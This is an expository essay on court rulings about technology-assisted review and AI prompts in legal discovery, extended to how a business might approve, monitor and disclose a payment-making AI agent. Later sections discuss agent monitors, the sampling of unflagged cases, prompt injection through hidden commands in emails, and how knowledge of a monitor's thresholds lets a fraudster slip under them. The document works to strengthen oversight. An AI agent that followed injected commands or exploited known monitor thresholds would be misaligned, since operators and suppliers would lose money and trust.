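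Judge James Chamblin allowed predictive coding anyway, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons. K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding* reproduces it. Landow had 60 days to process the documents and up to 60 more to hand them over, and the plaintiffs could still challenge the result as incomplete. Reed Smith (2012) told clients that the order was apparently the first to allow predictive coding without every party's agreement.

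Landow eventually produced about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents, according to Legal IT Insider's *Ediscovery*. Landow's lawyer estimated that removing the irrelevant ones by hand could have taken 20,000 hours and cost $1.5 million.

In *Dynamo Holdings* (2014), the Internal Revenue Service objected to TAR as an "unproven technology". The Tax Court disagreed, and its judge also doubted that the court should be involved in the choice, since he wouldn't tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its paper files. If the agency could later show that the response was incomplete, it could ask the court to order a fuller one.

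In 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* that it was "black letter law", meaning settled beyond argument, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. But the parties in *Rio Tinto* and in several of the cases he listed had agreed to use TAR, so those cases couldn't show what a court would do if one side objected. *Global Aerospace* and *Dynamo Holdings* support his claim better.

A party could still lose the choice by agreeing to another method. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), the insurer Progressive had agreed to run keyword searches and have people read the results. It later wanted to use TAR on the keyword results instead, but wasn't willing to run TAR on the whole collection. Judge Leen held Progressive to its agreement, even though she considered TAR "far more accurate" than either keywords or human review. In the same month, a Tennessee judge let the tire company Bridgestone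 make a similar change partway through its lawsuit against IBM. Bridgestone had offered to show IBM its seed documents, which may explain the different result.

### When the other side demands TAR

Peck thought it would be harder still to decide whether a court should impose TAR on an unwilling party. The plaintiffs in *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America* asked for that, although the defendants had already spent more than $1 million on keyword searches. The judge, Nan Nolan, held several days of hearings. According to K&L Gates' *In Kleen Products Litigation, Parties Stipulate that Predictive Coding is Not Required*, the plaintiffs dropped the demand in August 2012, at least temporarily. Peck later listed *Kleen* among the cases in which courts had refused to impose TAR, but the outcome looks more like a settlement.

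*Kleen Products LLC v. Packaging Corporation of America* (Nolan, 2012) opens with a passage from the Sedona Conference's Cooperation Proclamation. The proclamation calls for lawyers to be candid with each other during discovery, on the grounds that this gets their clients good results at a reasonable cost. Peck, an early signatory, had cited it in *Da Silva Moore* when he recommended that other lawyers consider being as open as MSL.

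In October 2012 a Delaware judge went further than the *Kleen* plaintiffs had. At the end of a hearing on other matters in *EORHB v. HOA Holdings* (the Hooters case), Vice Chancellor Laster told both sides to use predictive coding or explain why they shouldn't, though neither had asked for it. The parties later agreed, and Laster accepted, that only the defendant would use TAR, because the plaintiff had too few documents for it to save much money.

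Peck had to answer the question himself in a case against New York City. Pauline Hyles, who worked in the city's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her and replaced her with a white man because of her race. She wanted the city to search with TAR. The city preferred keywords, partly because of TAR's cost. Its salaried staff would read the documents, so it had less to gain from a shorter review. It also doubted that the two sides could work together on a seed set.

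In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Peck (2016) agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and wrote that he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. He relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, guidelines from the same legal think tank, under which "responding parties are best situated to evaluate" how to search their own files. He thought the Cooperation Proclamation didn't change this, because neither a judge nor an opponent can force a party to cooperate. The city's search had to be reasonable and proportionate, but the city didn't have to use the best tool. Peck added that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but wrote that "we are not there yet".

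*Hyles* helps show that judges in the earlier cases were deferring to the party producing the documents. That party could choose either TAR or keywords over an objection, so the deference helped TAR when the producing party wanted to use it.

Courts have good reasons to defer to the holder of the documents, which knows its own files and pays for the search. But deference also let New York City use a method that Judge Peck considered inferior. As a safeguard, the city might have to search again if Hyles found deficiencies. Under Sedona Principle 7, though, she would have to prove that the search was inadequate without being able to see what it had missed.

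### Ireland and England

The Irish High Court approved TAR over an objection in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v Quinn* (2015), as long as the process was transparent enough. The judge added that if the parties agree on terms in advance and the software is later found to have missed something, the other side is more likely to see the gap as "unfortunate but unavoidable" than as deliberate.

In *Pyrrho*, the first English judgment on TAR, both sides had agreed to use it and asked the court to approve. The claimants were suing former directors for tens of millions of pounds. Backup tapes held 17.6 million files, and removing duplicates left 3.1 million. Matthews, the judge, expected a full human review to cost at least several million pounds. Estimates for TAR ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees.

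Matthews listed ten factors in favor, many of them similar to Peck's, and none of any weight against. He added that software would apply one senior lawyer's judgment more consistently than dozens or hundreds of junior reviewers would. That is an advantage only if the senior lawyer's labels are right, since the software will also apply mistakes consistently. He also noted that the trial was more than a year away, which left time to try something else if TAR failed.

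Three months later, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, an English court approved TAR over a party's objection for the first time. A minority shareholder wanted the company to use keywords instead. The company estimated that TAR would cost about £132,000 and a keyword search at least £250,000, according to *Technology assisted review approved for use in English High Court litigation* (Freedman, 2016). The shareholder offered no evidence that TAR would do worse. The judge concluded that TAR "must be the way forward" (quoted in Austin, *English Court Rules that Respondents Can Use Predictive Coding in Contested Case*).

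The approvals in three countries are not strong confirmation, because the judges relied on much of the same evidence. The Irish judge quoted Grossman and Cormack's averages, which come from two hand-picked teams. Matthews then relied on the Irish decision and on *Da Silva Moore*. None of the three judges had results from the search he was approving.

### Would the same conditions work for agents?

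Judges accepted TAR partly because they could put off deciding whether it worked. The documents would still be there if the search failed, so the producing party could search again. An agent's mistakes are often harder to reverse. When the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudster, improving the monitor the following week won't recover the $4,200. An operator therefore needs better evidence before an agent starts work than Peck needed before MSL started training its software.

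The wholesaler can get some of that evidence by introducing the agent in stages, as MSL did with its software. It could begin by having the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release. If that goes well, the agent could make payments of up to $500 on its own, and later up to $5,000. Before each increase, someone should read a sample of the actions that the monitor didn't flag and test the monitor with forged invoices. The wholesaler can do all this without a court, and it should write down in advance what result would stop each increase, the step that Peck left out.

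Peck's objection to the 40,000-document cap applies to monitoring. Suppose the accounts manager has time to check 40 flagged actions a day, so the wholesaler sets the monitor to flag only the 40 most suspicious. If the next 50 look almost as bad, the limit is too low. The wholesaler can give the manager help or have the agent make fewer payments, but it can't know which it needs until it has looked at the actions below the cut-off.

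Approval should also lapse when an agent changes substantially. Peck warned that the *Da Silva Moore* protocol might not suit other cases, and Matthews pointed out that lawyers have to train the software again for each case. An agent can change while in use if the developer updates the model or the operator gives it new tools. The wholesaler should treat a substantial change like a new lawsuit and lower the payment limit until the agent passes the tests again.

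MSL's openness is harder to reproduce. MSL showed the plaintiffs its labels when it needed Peck's approval and the plaintiffs could object. The wholesaler's suppliers usually have no say in whether it uses an agent, so it has little reason to show them how it monitors one. The Irish judge's point about agreement could give it a reason, because its main suppliers may be less likely to treat a missed underpayment as deliberate if they have agreed to its monitoring.

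Judges' expertise may have mattered less than it seems. Peck had written and spoken about predictive coding, and Matthews had seen early versions of such software in the 1980s. But Chamblin made the contested *Global Aerospace* ruling in a local court, and Jones Day's *Predictive Coding* (2012) points out that this court didn't even allow electronic filing. Chamblin did hear arguments from two sides that each had a lot to lose. Peck also found it very helpful to have both sides' technical consultants at his hearings.

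Inside a company, the manager who approves an agent may also have promised the savings from it. The wholesaler could ask an internal auditor to argue against each increase in the agent's limit. An auditor on its payroll is a weaker opponent than the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs, but is better than having no opponent.

Companies can easily, perhaps too easily, justify agents on cost. Matthews compared the price of the search with the tens of millions of pounds at stake, but a wholesaler is more likely to compare the price of the agent with the wages it saves. An agent that can make 5,000 payments a day of up to $5,000 each could send out as much as $25 million a day, and the company should set its monitoring budget with that sum in mind.

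Operators choose their own agents and monitors, so they already have the freedom that Principle 6 gives producing parties. But they don't always have to answer for the result as a producing party does. New York City knew that Hyles would examine what it produced and could go back to Peck if she found gaps. A supplier that an operator's agent underpays by a few dollars an invoice may never notice, and no judge is already overseeing the matter. That operator can choose its method without much of the risk that made lawyers ask for permission.

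## Deciding what to disclose about a machine review

Once a party could use TAR, it had to decide how much of the process to show the other side. MSL let the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs see almost everything its lawyers labeled, but as judges' approval became routine, producing parties had less reason to disclose so much. In *Rio Tinto* in 2015, Peck wrote that the question of how transparent to be about training documents "remains open" and that judges had ruled both ways when the parties didn't agree.

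### From naming the tool to labeling together

A producing party has roughly six options, from almost no disclosure to shared control of the training. Each gives the other side a chance to catch different mistakes.

| What the other side gets | Mistakes it could catch |
|---|---|
| The software's name and version | An unsuitable tool |
| A description of the method | Files that never reached the software |
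| Results, such as estimated recall | A search that stopped too early |
| A random sample of training documents | Wrong labels, if they are common |
| The whole seed set | Wrong labels, including rare ones |
| A share in the labeling | Disagreements about what is responsive, before training starts |

The mining companies in *Rio Tinto* agreed to everything except joint labeling. Before starting, each had to name its software and the person in charge of it, and list whose files it would search. If a company first used keywords to shrink the collection, it had to disclose the keywords and the number of documents they removed, and read a random sample of those documents. It also had to count the documents the software couldn't process and have people review all of them. These last two requirements covered documents that a recall figure often leaves out.

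An accurate description of the method can still give little information. Peck told the companies that their draft was "somewhat vague and generic", so they added a letter explaining the steps. In its part of the letter, Rio Tinto said that training would continue until its lawyers were "satisfied with the metrics achieved", but it didn't specify what recall would satisfy them.

At the end of the review, each company had to report how many documents the software had excluded, how many of those were sampled, how many of the sample were responsive, and the recall these figures implied.

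Both companies also agreed to hand over their non-privileged control, seed and training documents with the labels. The recipient had five business days to dispute the labels on a control or seed set of up to 4,000 documents, which meant reading as many as 800 documents a day. To protect irrelevant business papers, the companies marked the non-responsive documents "Highly Confidential". The opponent could use them only to check the labeling and then had to return or destroy them.

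Judge Cote ordered a similar disclosure in July 2012 in *FHFA v. HSBC*, a lawsuit by the Federal Housing Finance Agency against the bank HSBC. She gave the agency access to every non-privileged document in the seed set, responsive or not.

The parties in the litigation over the diabetes drug Actos went further that same month. Under their protocol, experts from each side reviewed and labeled the seed set at the same time, so they could argue about a document before the software was trained on it. They would probably disagree often, given that the two later Verizon teams had an overlap of only 28%. A drawback for the requesting party is that it will find it harder to complain about the results of training that its own expert took part in.

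A year later, in lawsuits over Biomet's hip implants, Judge Miller said he could find no authority to make Biomet share its seed documents with the plaintiffs, but he suggested that Biomet rethink its refusal. The rules give his position some support, because they entitle a party to relevant material, and the producing party considers the non-responsive part of a seed set irrelevant. But this argument is circular if the parties dispute whether the producing party labeled those documents correctly.

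Peck didn't have to choose between Cote's approach and Miller's, because the companies in *Rio Tinto* had already agreed. He therefore took no position on whether he would order a party to hand over its seed set, as Reed Smith pointed out to clients.

### What a seed set can and can't reveal

The main argument for disclosing the seed set is that mistakes in it can spread. A contract lawyer who wrongly rejects an email during a manual review hides only that email. If a lawyer makes the same mistake while training software, the software may give low scores to hundreds of similar emails, which nobody will then read. This is a reason to ask for more disclosure from TAR users than from people who review by hand, despite Peck's rule against holding TAR to a higher standard.

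Such mistakes happened in *Bridgestone v. IBM*. Bridgestone had offered IBM its seed documents, both responsive and non-responsive, and the judge had said that he "expects full openness in the matter". In January 2015 the parties told the judge that some seed documents listed as non-responsive were responsive. Peck recounts this in a footnote to *Rio Tinto* but doesn't say which side noticed, how many labels were wrong or how they affected the search. The case is therefore good evidence that training labels can be wrong, but weaker evidence that IBM's access to the documents exposed the mistake.

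One argument against disclosure is that it reveals how the disclosing party's lawyers think. American law protects "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, partly so that an opponent can't borrow their analysis. *Safeguarding the Seed Set*, a 2015 article by John Facciola and Philip Favro that Peck cites, argues that seed documents may deserve this protection. The argument is strongest when lawyers pick the documents by hand. If a company's lawyers choose 50 emails about one meeting as training examples, the opponent can infer that the lawyers are worried about that meeting. A randomly drawn seed set reveals much less.

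Grossman and Cormack object for a different reason. In a passage that Peck quotes, they warn that disclosing the seed or training set "offers false comfort to the requesting party". An opponent who checks every label and finds no mistakes still doesn't know how well the software will do on the rest of the collection. Suppose a seed set includes emails about pricing but none of the chat messages in which employees discussed prices using code words. The software could miss those chats even if every label were right, and the opponent would have no way to tell from the labels that those examples were missing.

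The method matters too. Peck notes that under continuous active learning (CAL) the contents of the seed set are "much less significant", since the software keeps learning from each new label. If reviewers read 11,000 documents, the first 500 supply less than 5% of the labels, so scattered mistakes in that batch will probably do little lasting harm. The Redgrave data supports this, since CAL matched the expert slightly better than the contract lawyers who had trained it did.

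CAL offers much less protection if the lawyers make the same mistake every time. If they believe that a request for documents about "cancellations" doesn't cover complaints about cancellation fees, they will reject those complaints in every batch, and each batch will reinforce the narrow reading in the software. A sample of labels from any stage of the review could reveal the problem, so CAL's lower reliance on its first batch isn't a good reason to refuse all disclosure.

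Peck listed three other ways for the requesting party to check a review. It can look for gaps in what it received, such as a report that several emails mention but nobody produced. The producing party can also estimate recall at the end and check samples of the documents the software rejected. The last two checks usually depend on the producing party's own judgment of what is responsive. If that judgment is too narrow, the party's reviewers will apply the same narrow definition to the sample of rejected documents and report that the search missed very little.

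### Uber's 300 documents

That problem came before Judge Thomas Hixson in *FTC v. Uber*. The Federal Trade Commission accuses Uber of signing people up for its paid subscription, Uber One, without their consent. In March, a magistrate judge had already ordered Uber to produce internal files after the FTC complained that it had received only 72 documents (Atkins, 2026, *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*).

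The dispute over TAR began when the FTC projected the size of Uber's production. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said this part of its production was 25% complete. The FTC multiplied by four and called the result, 72,000, "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that the 25% figure excluded messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the total would probably be around 156,000. Both sides used the same percentage, so better arithmetic couldn't settle whether Uber's reviewers were rejecting too many documents.

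Uber's reviewers marked only about 10% of documents responsive, a figure that was just as ambiguous. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad and pulled in a lot of irrelevant material. The FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly. Hixson thought there was "no real way to answer that question without data", according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court*, which quotes the July 2, 2026 order at length. He ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set.

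Hixson explained that parties using TAR sometimes exchange training documents at the start and validation results at the end, and then bring him any disagreements about what is responsive. Uber and the FTC had no such arrangement. Uber's reviewers were training the software with labels that the FTC couldn't see. If the sample showed that the software had been trained badly, Hixson could order Uber to retrain it.

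Uber argued that training documents were work product and cited *Winfield v. City of New York*, a 2017 decision. The FTC cited the same decision to support its request for disclosure. The plaintiffs in *Winfield* had objected to how the city was labeling documents to train its software, and the court had ordered the city to give them a sample of 300 non-privileged documents. Hixson observed that the *Winfield* court had granted the kind of relief the FTC wanted, even though Uber had cited the case.

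He also thought Uber's argument would protect too much. If a non-responsive document is work product because it reveals a lawyer's decision, a responsive one must be work product for the same reason, and no document review could lead to a production. This answers the argument about labels well, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about hand-picked seed sets, where the lawyers' selection of documents reveals more than the labels do. A random sample of 300 largely avoids that concern because it doesn't give the opponent the whole selection.

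The parties also disagreed about which documents to draw the 300 from. Uber suggested the output of the finished model, while the FTC wanted the seed set, the first documents labeled, to see whether the training had gone wrong from the beginning. Hixson sided with the FTC. The 10% rate had stayed fairly constant, which suggested to him that the reviewers had been consistent throughout. Uber could also deliver a sample of the seed set by July 10, but couldn't sample the output until it finished producing documents on July 13.

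A sample of 300 can reveal a lot when few documents are responsive. Suppose Uber's reviewers labeled 1,000 seed documents and marked 100 responsive and 900 non-responsive. If 5% of the 900 were actually responsive, the reviewers would have missed 45 of 145 responsive documents, or 31%. The FTC would expect to find about 15 of these mistakes in its sample. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the error rate among the documents marked non-responsive was below about 1%, because at a 1% rate a sample of 300 would contain no mistakes only 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300).

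The same example shows why Uber couldn't answer the FTC's question with its recall figure. If a search found 75 of the 100 documents that reviewers considered responsive, its reported recall would be 75%. If it also missed the 45 responsive documents that the reviewers had wrongly rejected, its real recall would be 75 out of 145, or 52%.

A random sample is much less likely than the whole set to reveal a single important mistake. If the rejected part of the seed set contained 3,000 documents, a sample of 300 would have only a 10% chance of including any particular one. An opponent looking for one damaging email would do better with the whole set, which the agency got in *FHFA v. HSBC*.

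The FTC also asked Uber to aim for 85% recall instead of 75%. Hixson refused because Uber had to finish its production in 11 days, and a change that late was "not practical or feasible". He didn't rule that 75% was high enough. The FTC may not have lost much. The higher target would have brought in about 13% more of the documents that Uber's reviewers considered responsive, but it wouldn't have corrected the reviewers if they were reading the requests too narrowly.

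Even after *FTC v. Uber*, a requesting party can't always get training documents just by asking. The same federal district had decided *Schulte v. LinkedIn* two days earlier. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) concludes from *Schulte* that courts still resist "discovery on discovery", a demand to inspect how the other side searched, unless the requesting party has evidence of a specific deficiency. The FTC had no proof of one in *Uber* either, but it could point to a low responsiveness rate with two plausible explanations.

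### Disclosing the prompt

When a language model does the review, the lawyers' instructions to it largely take the place of a seed set. On July 7, 2026, five days after the Uber order, Judge Robert Illman approved a protocol in *James v. Cerebras* that requires a party using AI to disclose all its prompts, along with any templates, instruction sets and settings that guide the system. A party that changes a prompt after serving its protocol has three business days to send the other side a copy with the changes marked.

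The parties had agreed to these terms, which eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* describes in detail. They also have to disclose the model they use, its version and where it runs, and any search terms, date ranges or other filters they apply before running the model on the documents. They have to list any kinds of files they exclude from the AI review, such as images, spreadsheets or badly scanned pages, and explain how they will review those files instead. The protocol also sets terms for sampling the excluded documents, including a limit on the elusion rate.

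An opposing lawyer can check a prompt more easily than a seed set because a prompt takes only a few minutes to read. Suppose a request covers both signing up for a subscription and canceling it, but the prompt mentions only canceling. The lawyer would notice the omission at once. To find the same mistake in a seed set, the lawyer would have to read hundreds of rejected documents and see what the wrongly rejected ones had in common.

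The marked-up changes are useful for a similar reason. If a company narrows its prompt after the first batch of results turns up embarrassing emails, the other side will at least know and can ask why. An opponent who receives only the final prompt might find its definition sensible.

But a good prompt doesn't guarantee good decisions. The model may misread jargon or apply a clear definition inconsistently, and detailed guidelines didn't reliably help Webber's two students either. The prompt also has no effect on a spreadsheet the model never receives. So the opponent still needs to see samples of the model's decisions, and the list of excluded files may be as important as the prompt.

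eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties hadn't treated their prompts as work product. Prompts do have a stronger claim to that protection than seed documents. The emails in a seed set existed before the lawsuit, whereas a lawyer writes a prompt for the case and may explain in it what the client hopes to prove. Hixson's answer to Uber wouldn't work here, because a company can produce responsive emails without revealing the text of its prompt. The Cerebras parties settled the matter by agreement, so Illman didn't have to decide it. Lawyers who expect to share a prompt can reduce the risk by defining what is responsive and leaving out their theory of the case.

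### An expert who used AI as a sieve

In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut required a party to disclose prompts over its objection, although the prompts came from an expert witness's review, not from a party's search of its own files. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had to find what she needed in the documents the defendants produced. Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, ran the documents through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Oreskes testified that she used "AI as a sieve" to pick out documents that could be relevant to a particular question.

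Shell wanted to see the prompts. CLF replied that Oreskes had used search terms, all of which it had already handed over. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) quotes his reasoning that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery", and that the way Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her methodology. The two sides had agreed to protect experts' "notes, drafts, or communications", but Farrish didn't think the agreement clearly covered prompts.

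According to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata*, Farrish accepted that Shell needed evidence that CLF was withholding something, and he found it in Kaurov's written declaration, which mentioned "prompts". He ordered CLF either to disclose any further prompts or to confirm formally, after a diligent search, that none existed. The court could punish CLF if that confirmation later proved untrue.

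CLF objected, and the district court put the order on hold. Shell's lawyers argued against the delay, writing that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026) reports. CLF could have said much the same, since it wanted the court to treat prompts like the search terms and notes that experts have always used. The two sides disagreed about whether a prompt is more like a private note to an assistant, which the agreement protects, or the rule by which a scientist selects data, which the other side needs to see to judge the result. Farrish's view seems right for prompts that decided which documents Oreskes read, because a slanted prompt could have kept unfavorable documents from reaching her.

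The district judge, Vernon Oliver, upheld the order in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* and added a second reason. Federal rules require an expert's report to give the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver held that prompts used to choose the expert's documents are part of that basis. The side presenting the expert would therefore have to disclose those prompts with the report, even without a request. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the foundation has until December 18 to comply.

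Nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. CLF told Shell in August 2025 that it hadn't stored the experimental ones. The Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co* lists a December 2025 motion in which Shell asked for the AI materials or, failing that, sanctions over evidence that CLF hadn't preserved. A court can't recover lost prompts, even if it punishes the party that lost them. Seed documents are easier to preserve because they already exist and the review software stores their labels.

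Mayer Brown considers the legal basis for Farrish's ruling weak and worries about demands for every abandoned draft and chat log. Oliver's second reason strengthens the legal basis, but the worry about volume is fair. An expert may try dozens of prompts before finding one that works, and most of them don't affect the report. Shell most needed the prompts that filtered documents and the record of what each one returned.

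The ruling may not help a requesting party that wants to see a producing party's prompts. Oreskes will offer her opinions as evidence, so the other side can test how she reached them. Peck made a similar distinction in *Da Silva Moore* between expert testimony and a party's search of its own files. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) finds that courts have so far focused more on who wrote the prompts, why, and under what terms of service than on the technology.

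### Which disclosures caught mistakes

The least open kinds of disclosure seem to have exposed very few mistakes. These cases include no mention of a mistake discovered because a party named its software or described its method in general terms. Result figures were somewhat more useful. They gave the FTC reason to suspect a problem with Uber's review, but the FTC couldn't tell from them whether the search terms or the reviewers were responsible.

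The clearest mistakes were in what people had told the software to do. In *Bridgestone*, the mistakes were wrong labels. Prompts revealed a more serious problem in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, where an expert witness used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M. The title of Koebler (2026), *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, comes from one of the expert's instructions. The expert could have truthfully described the method as "AI-assisted drafting" without revealing that instruction to the other side. The expert was writing an argument, not searching for documents, but a document-search prompt could be slanted in the same way.

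These few cases can't show how often disclosure works. A party that checks a seed set and finds nothing wrong has no reason to tell a judge, so most such checks go unrecorded, and some of those parties may have been right to be reassured. Even so, a requesting party that can get only one disclosure should probably ask for a random sample of rejected documents and read them itself, because that is the only inexpensive check that doesn't rely on the producing party's idea of what is responsive.

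The requesting party should also ask early. MSL agreed to show its labels after every training round, when a correction would have required little more than another round. The FTC was due to get Uber's 300 documents on July 10, three days before Uber's deadline for handing over everything else. If the sample revealed bad training, Uber would have to retrain its software and search again after the deadline.

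## Deciding what to disclose about an AI agent

An opposing lawyer can learn something from TAR training documents because there are only a few thousand of them, all labeled for the same question. By contrast, the developer of an AI agent's underlying model trained it on more text than anyone could read, and almost none of that text concerned the job the operator later gave the agent. The wholesaler's suppliers could receive all of it and still not know whether the agent would pay a forged invoice.

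ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* points out that LinkedIn's language-model tool in *Schulte* didn't have a seed set to disclose either. The plaintiffs wanted to examine the process, but LinkedIn had already done more than the order governing the search required by naming the tool and answering their follow-up questions. The only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was the size of the collection under review, 204,444 documents, and the judge didn't accept the count alone as evidence of a problem. Berman and colleagues note that the decision leaves open questions about prompts and testing.

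People outside a company will probably do no better by simply asking to inspect its AI. They need to know which records would show how the agent behaves in its actual job.

### What an operator could show

The model's name and version are the easiest things to disclose. With them, an outsider can look up the model's known weaknesses and check whether the monitor runs on the same model. It may often do so, since few models are in wide use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. But the name and version don't show what the wholesaler has told the agent to do or how much money the agent can send.

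The agent's instructions are the nearest thing to the prompts in *James v. Cerebras*. If the instructions are to update a supplier's record whenever the supplier emails new bank details, any supplier who reads them will see that nobody calls to check. The wholesaler may not have the full text, though. On HubSpot's agent platform, for example, businesses fill in the blanks of a prompt template. An agent with good instructions can also still misbehave if it follows commands that a stranger has hidden in an email or web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

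A list of the agent's tools and permissions shows how much harm the agent could do. The list should cover everything the agent can reach, including files nobody has asked it to open. A December 2, 2026, ruling in *Airbnb v. Tillman* shows why.

Alan Tillman is representing himself against Airbnb in a trademark lawsuit. Airbnb had given him confidential files under a protective order, a court order that limits what a party may do with the other side's documents. Before submitting such files to an AI tool, he had to certify in writing that he could delete them from the tool, that unauthorized people couldn't access them and that the tool was secure. Tillman kept the files in a folder on his computer and let Codex, OpenAI's agent, work in that folder. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded" (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

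The magistrate judge, Jennifer Wieland, ruled that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had conceded that Codex reviewed an expert report, so it is less clear that the ruling applies to a folder that an agent could open but never did. Still, if the wholesaler's agent can reach a shared drive that holds staff pay records, the wholesaler should assume those records belong on the list.

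Permissions don't show how the agent will behave within them. The $4,200 payment to the fraudster broke no limit.

The monitor's instructions show what the wholesaler counts as harm. If they mention forged invoices and duplicate payments but not underpayments, suppliers will know that nobody is looking for underpayments. The instructions are also the most dangerous item to publish, because a fraudster who learned that the monitor flags first payments above $4,000 to a new account would send an invoice for $3,900.

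Test results can show how often the monitor caught planted forgeries. Their value depends on who chose the forgeries and whether the test used the wholesaler's own set-up, since a developer's tests of the model alone don't cover the wholesaler's inbox or supplier records. Disclosing that a test took place is of little use without its method and results. For example, HubSpot discloses that the firm PacketLabs tried to break into its agent product, but Staufer and colleagues found no details of either.

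Only the logs record what the agent actually did for the wholesaler. But they are long, full of details about other people's business, and omit any actions the software failed to record.

### A random sample of unflagged cases

When Uber and the FTC disagreed about labels that the FTC couldn't see, the judge ordered a random sample of 300 rejected documents. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to have someone outside the company read a random sample of 300 logs that the monitor judged harmless.

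The wholesaler should sample whole cases rather than single log entries, because the change of bank details and the later payment each look ordinary alone. Each case should run from the arrival of an invoice to its payment and include any earlier change to that supplier's record.

The wholesaler shouldn't choose the cases. OpenAI tried to choose which evidence to disclose in the copyright lawsuits brought by *The New York Times* and others. The plaintiffs wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI proposed to search for the ones that involved their work and hand over only those. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, rejected the idea, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that ruling in January 2026, and OpenAI had to produce the entire sample. The National Law Review (2026) called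 the conversations OpenAI had wanted to hand over "cherry-picked".

For the agent, the wholesaler could first give the outsider a numbered list of every unflagged case in the period. The outsider would then draw 300 numbers at random. If the wholesaler knew the numbers in advance, it could arrange the list around them. The outsider should also compare the full list of cases, flagged and unflagged, with the wholesaler's bank statements. A payment that appears on a statement but not on the list was never logged, so no sample of logs would have found it.

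The wholesaler can redact bank account numbers by replacing each one with a code, using the same code every time that account appears. The reader would then see that a supplier's payments moved from account A to account B, without learning either number. Blacking out the numbers would hide that change. Names can be coded the same way, while amounts and dates should stay visible.

Even with all of this, the reader may not recognize a fraud. The FTC's lawyers can read an email and decide whether it is responsive. Someone reading the wholesaler's log would see the same polite email with new bank details and the same matching invoice that the agent saw, followed by a payment. To find out whether the change was genuine, someone has to call the supplier on a number from before the change. To find underpayments, the reader needs the original invoices and orders, since the agent's record of them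 may be wrong. Without these checks, 300 logs that look clean could still contain frauds or underpayments.

The table shows how likely the reader is to find nothing wrong at different error rates, assuming the reader checks every case properly. The daily figures also assume that the agent makes 5,000 payments a day and that the monitor flags very few of them.

| Share of unflagged cases that are bad | Bad payments a day | Expected in a sample of 300 | Chance that the sample contains none |
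|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 50 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 97% |

As with Uber's documents, a sample of 300 payments with no errors gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. That would reassure suppliers who suspect that the agent routinely takes a few dollars off their invoices. But it would provide almost no evidence about fraud, which might affect one payment in 10,000. A sample of 300 made sense for Uber because its reviewers could easily have been wrong about several percent of the documents they rejected. An agent with that error rate would already be losing the wholesaler a lot of money.

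The same 300 checks can reveal more if the outsider focuses them where fraud is likely. Suppose suppliers' bank details changed 600 times last year and the monitor flagged none of the changes. If the outsider calls suppliers about a random 300 of those changes and all 300 are genuine, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that at most four of the 600 were fraudulent. The calls would reveal nothing about underpayments, so the wholesaler and its suppliers have to agree on what worries them before anyone draws a sample.

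### What companies disclose now

Such a sample is not standard practice. Developers of the leading models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, but most of these cover the model and not the agent built with it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 agents they studied: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

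Business agents like the wholesaler's had the most gaps. The index has eight safety-related entries for each agent, and 66% of these were blank for business agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. A company may have run tests that the index doesn't show, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and corrections from the companies, and just four companies sent substantive comments. But when an entry is blank, a customer choosing a product has no information on that point.

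The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes some disclosure compulsory for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most powerful models. When they release a new model, they must publish a report with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

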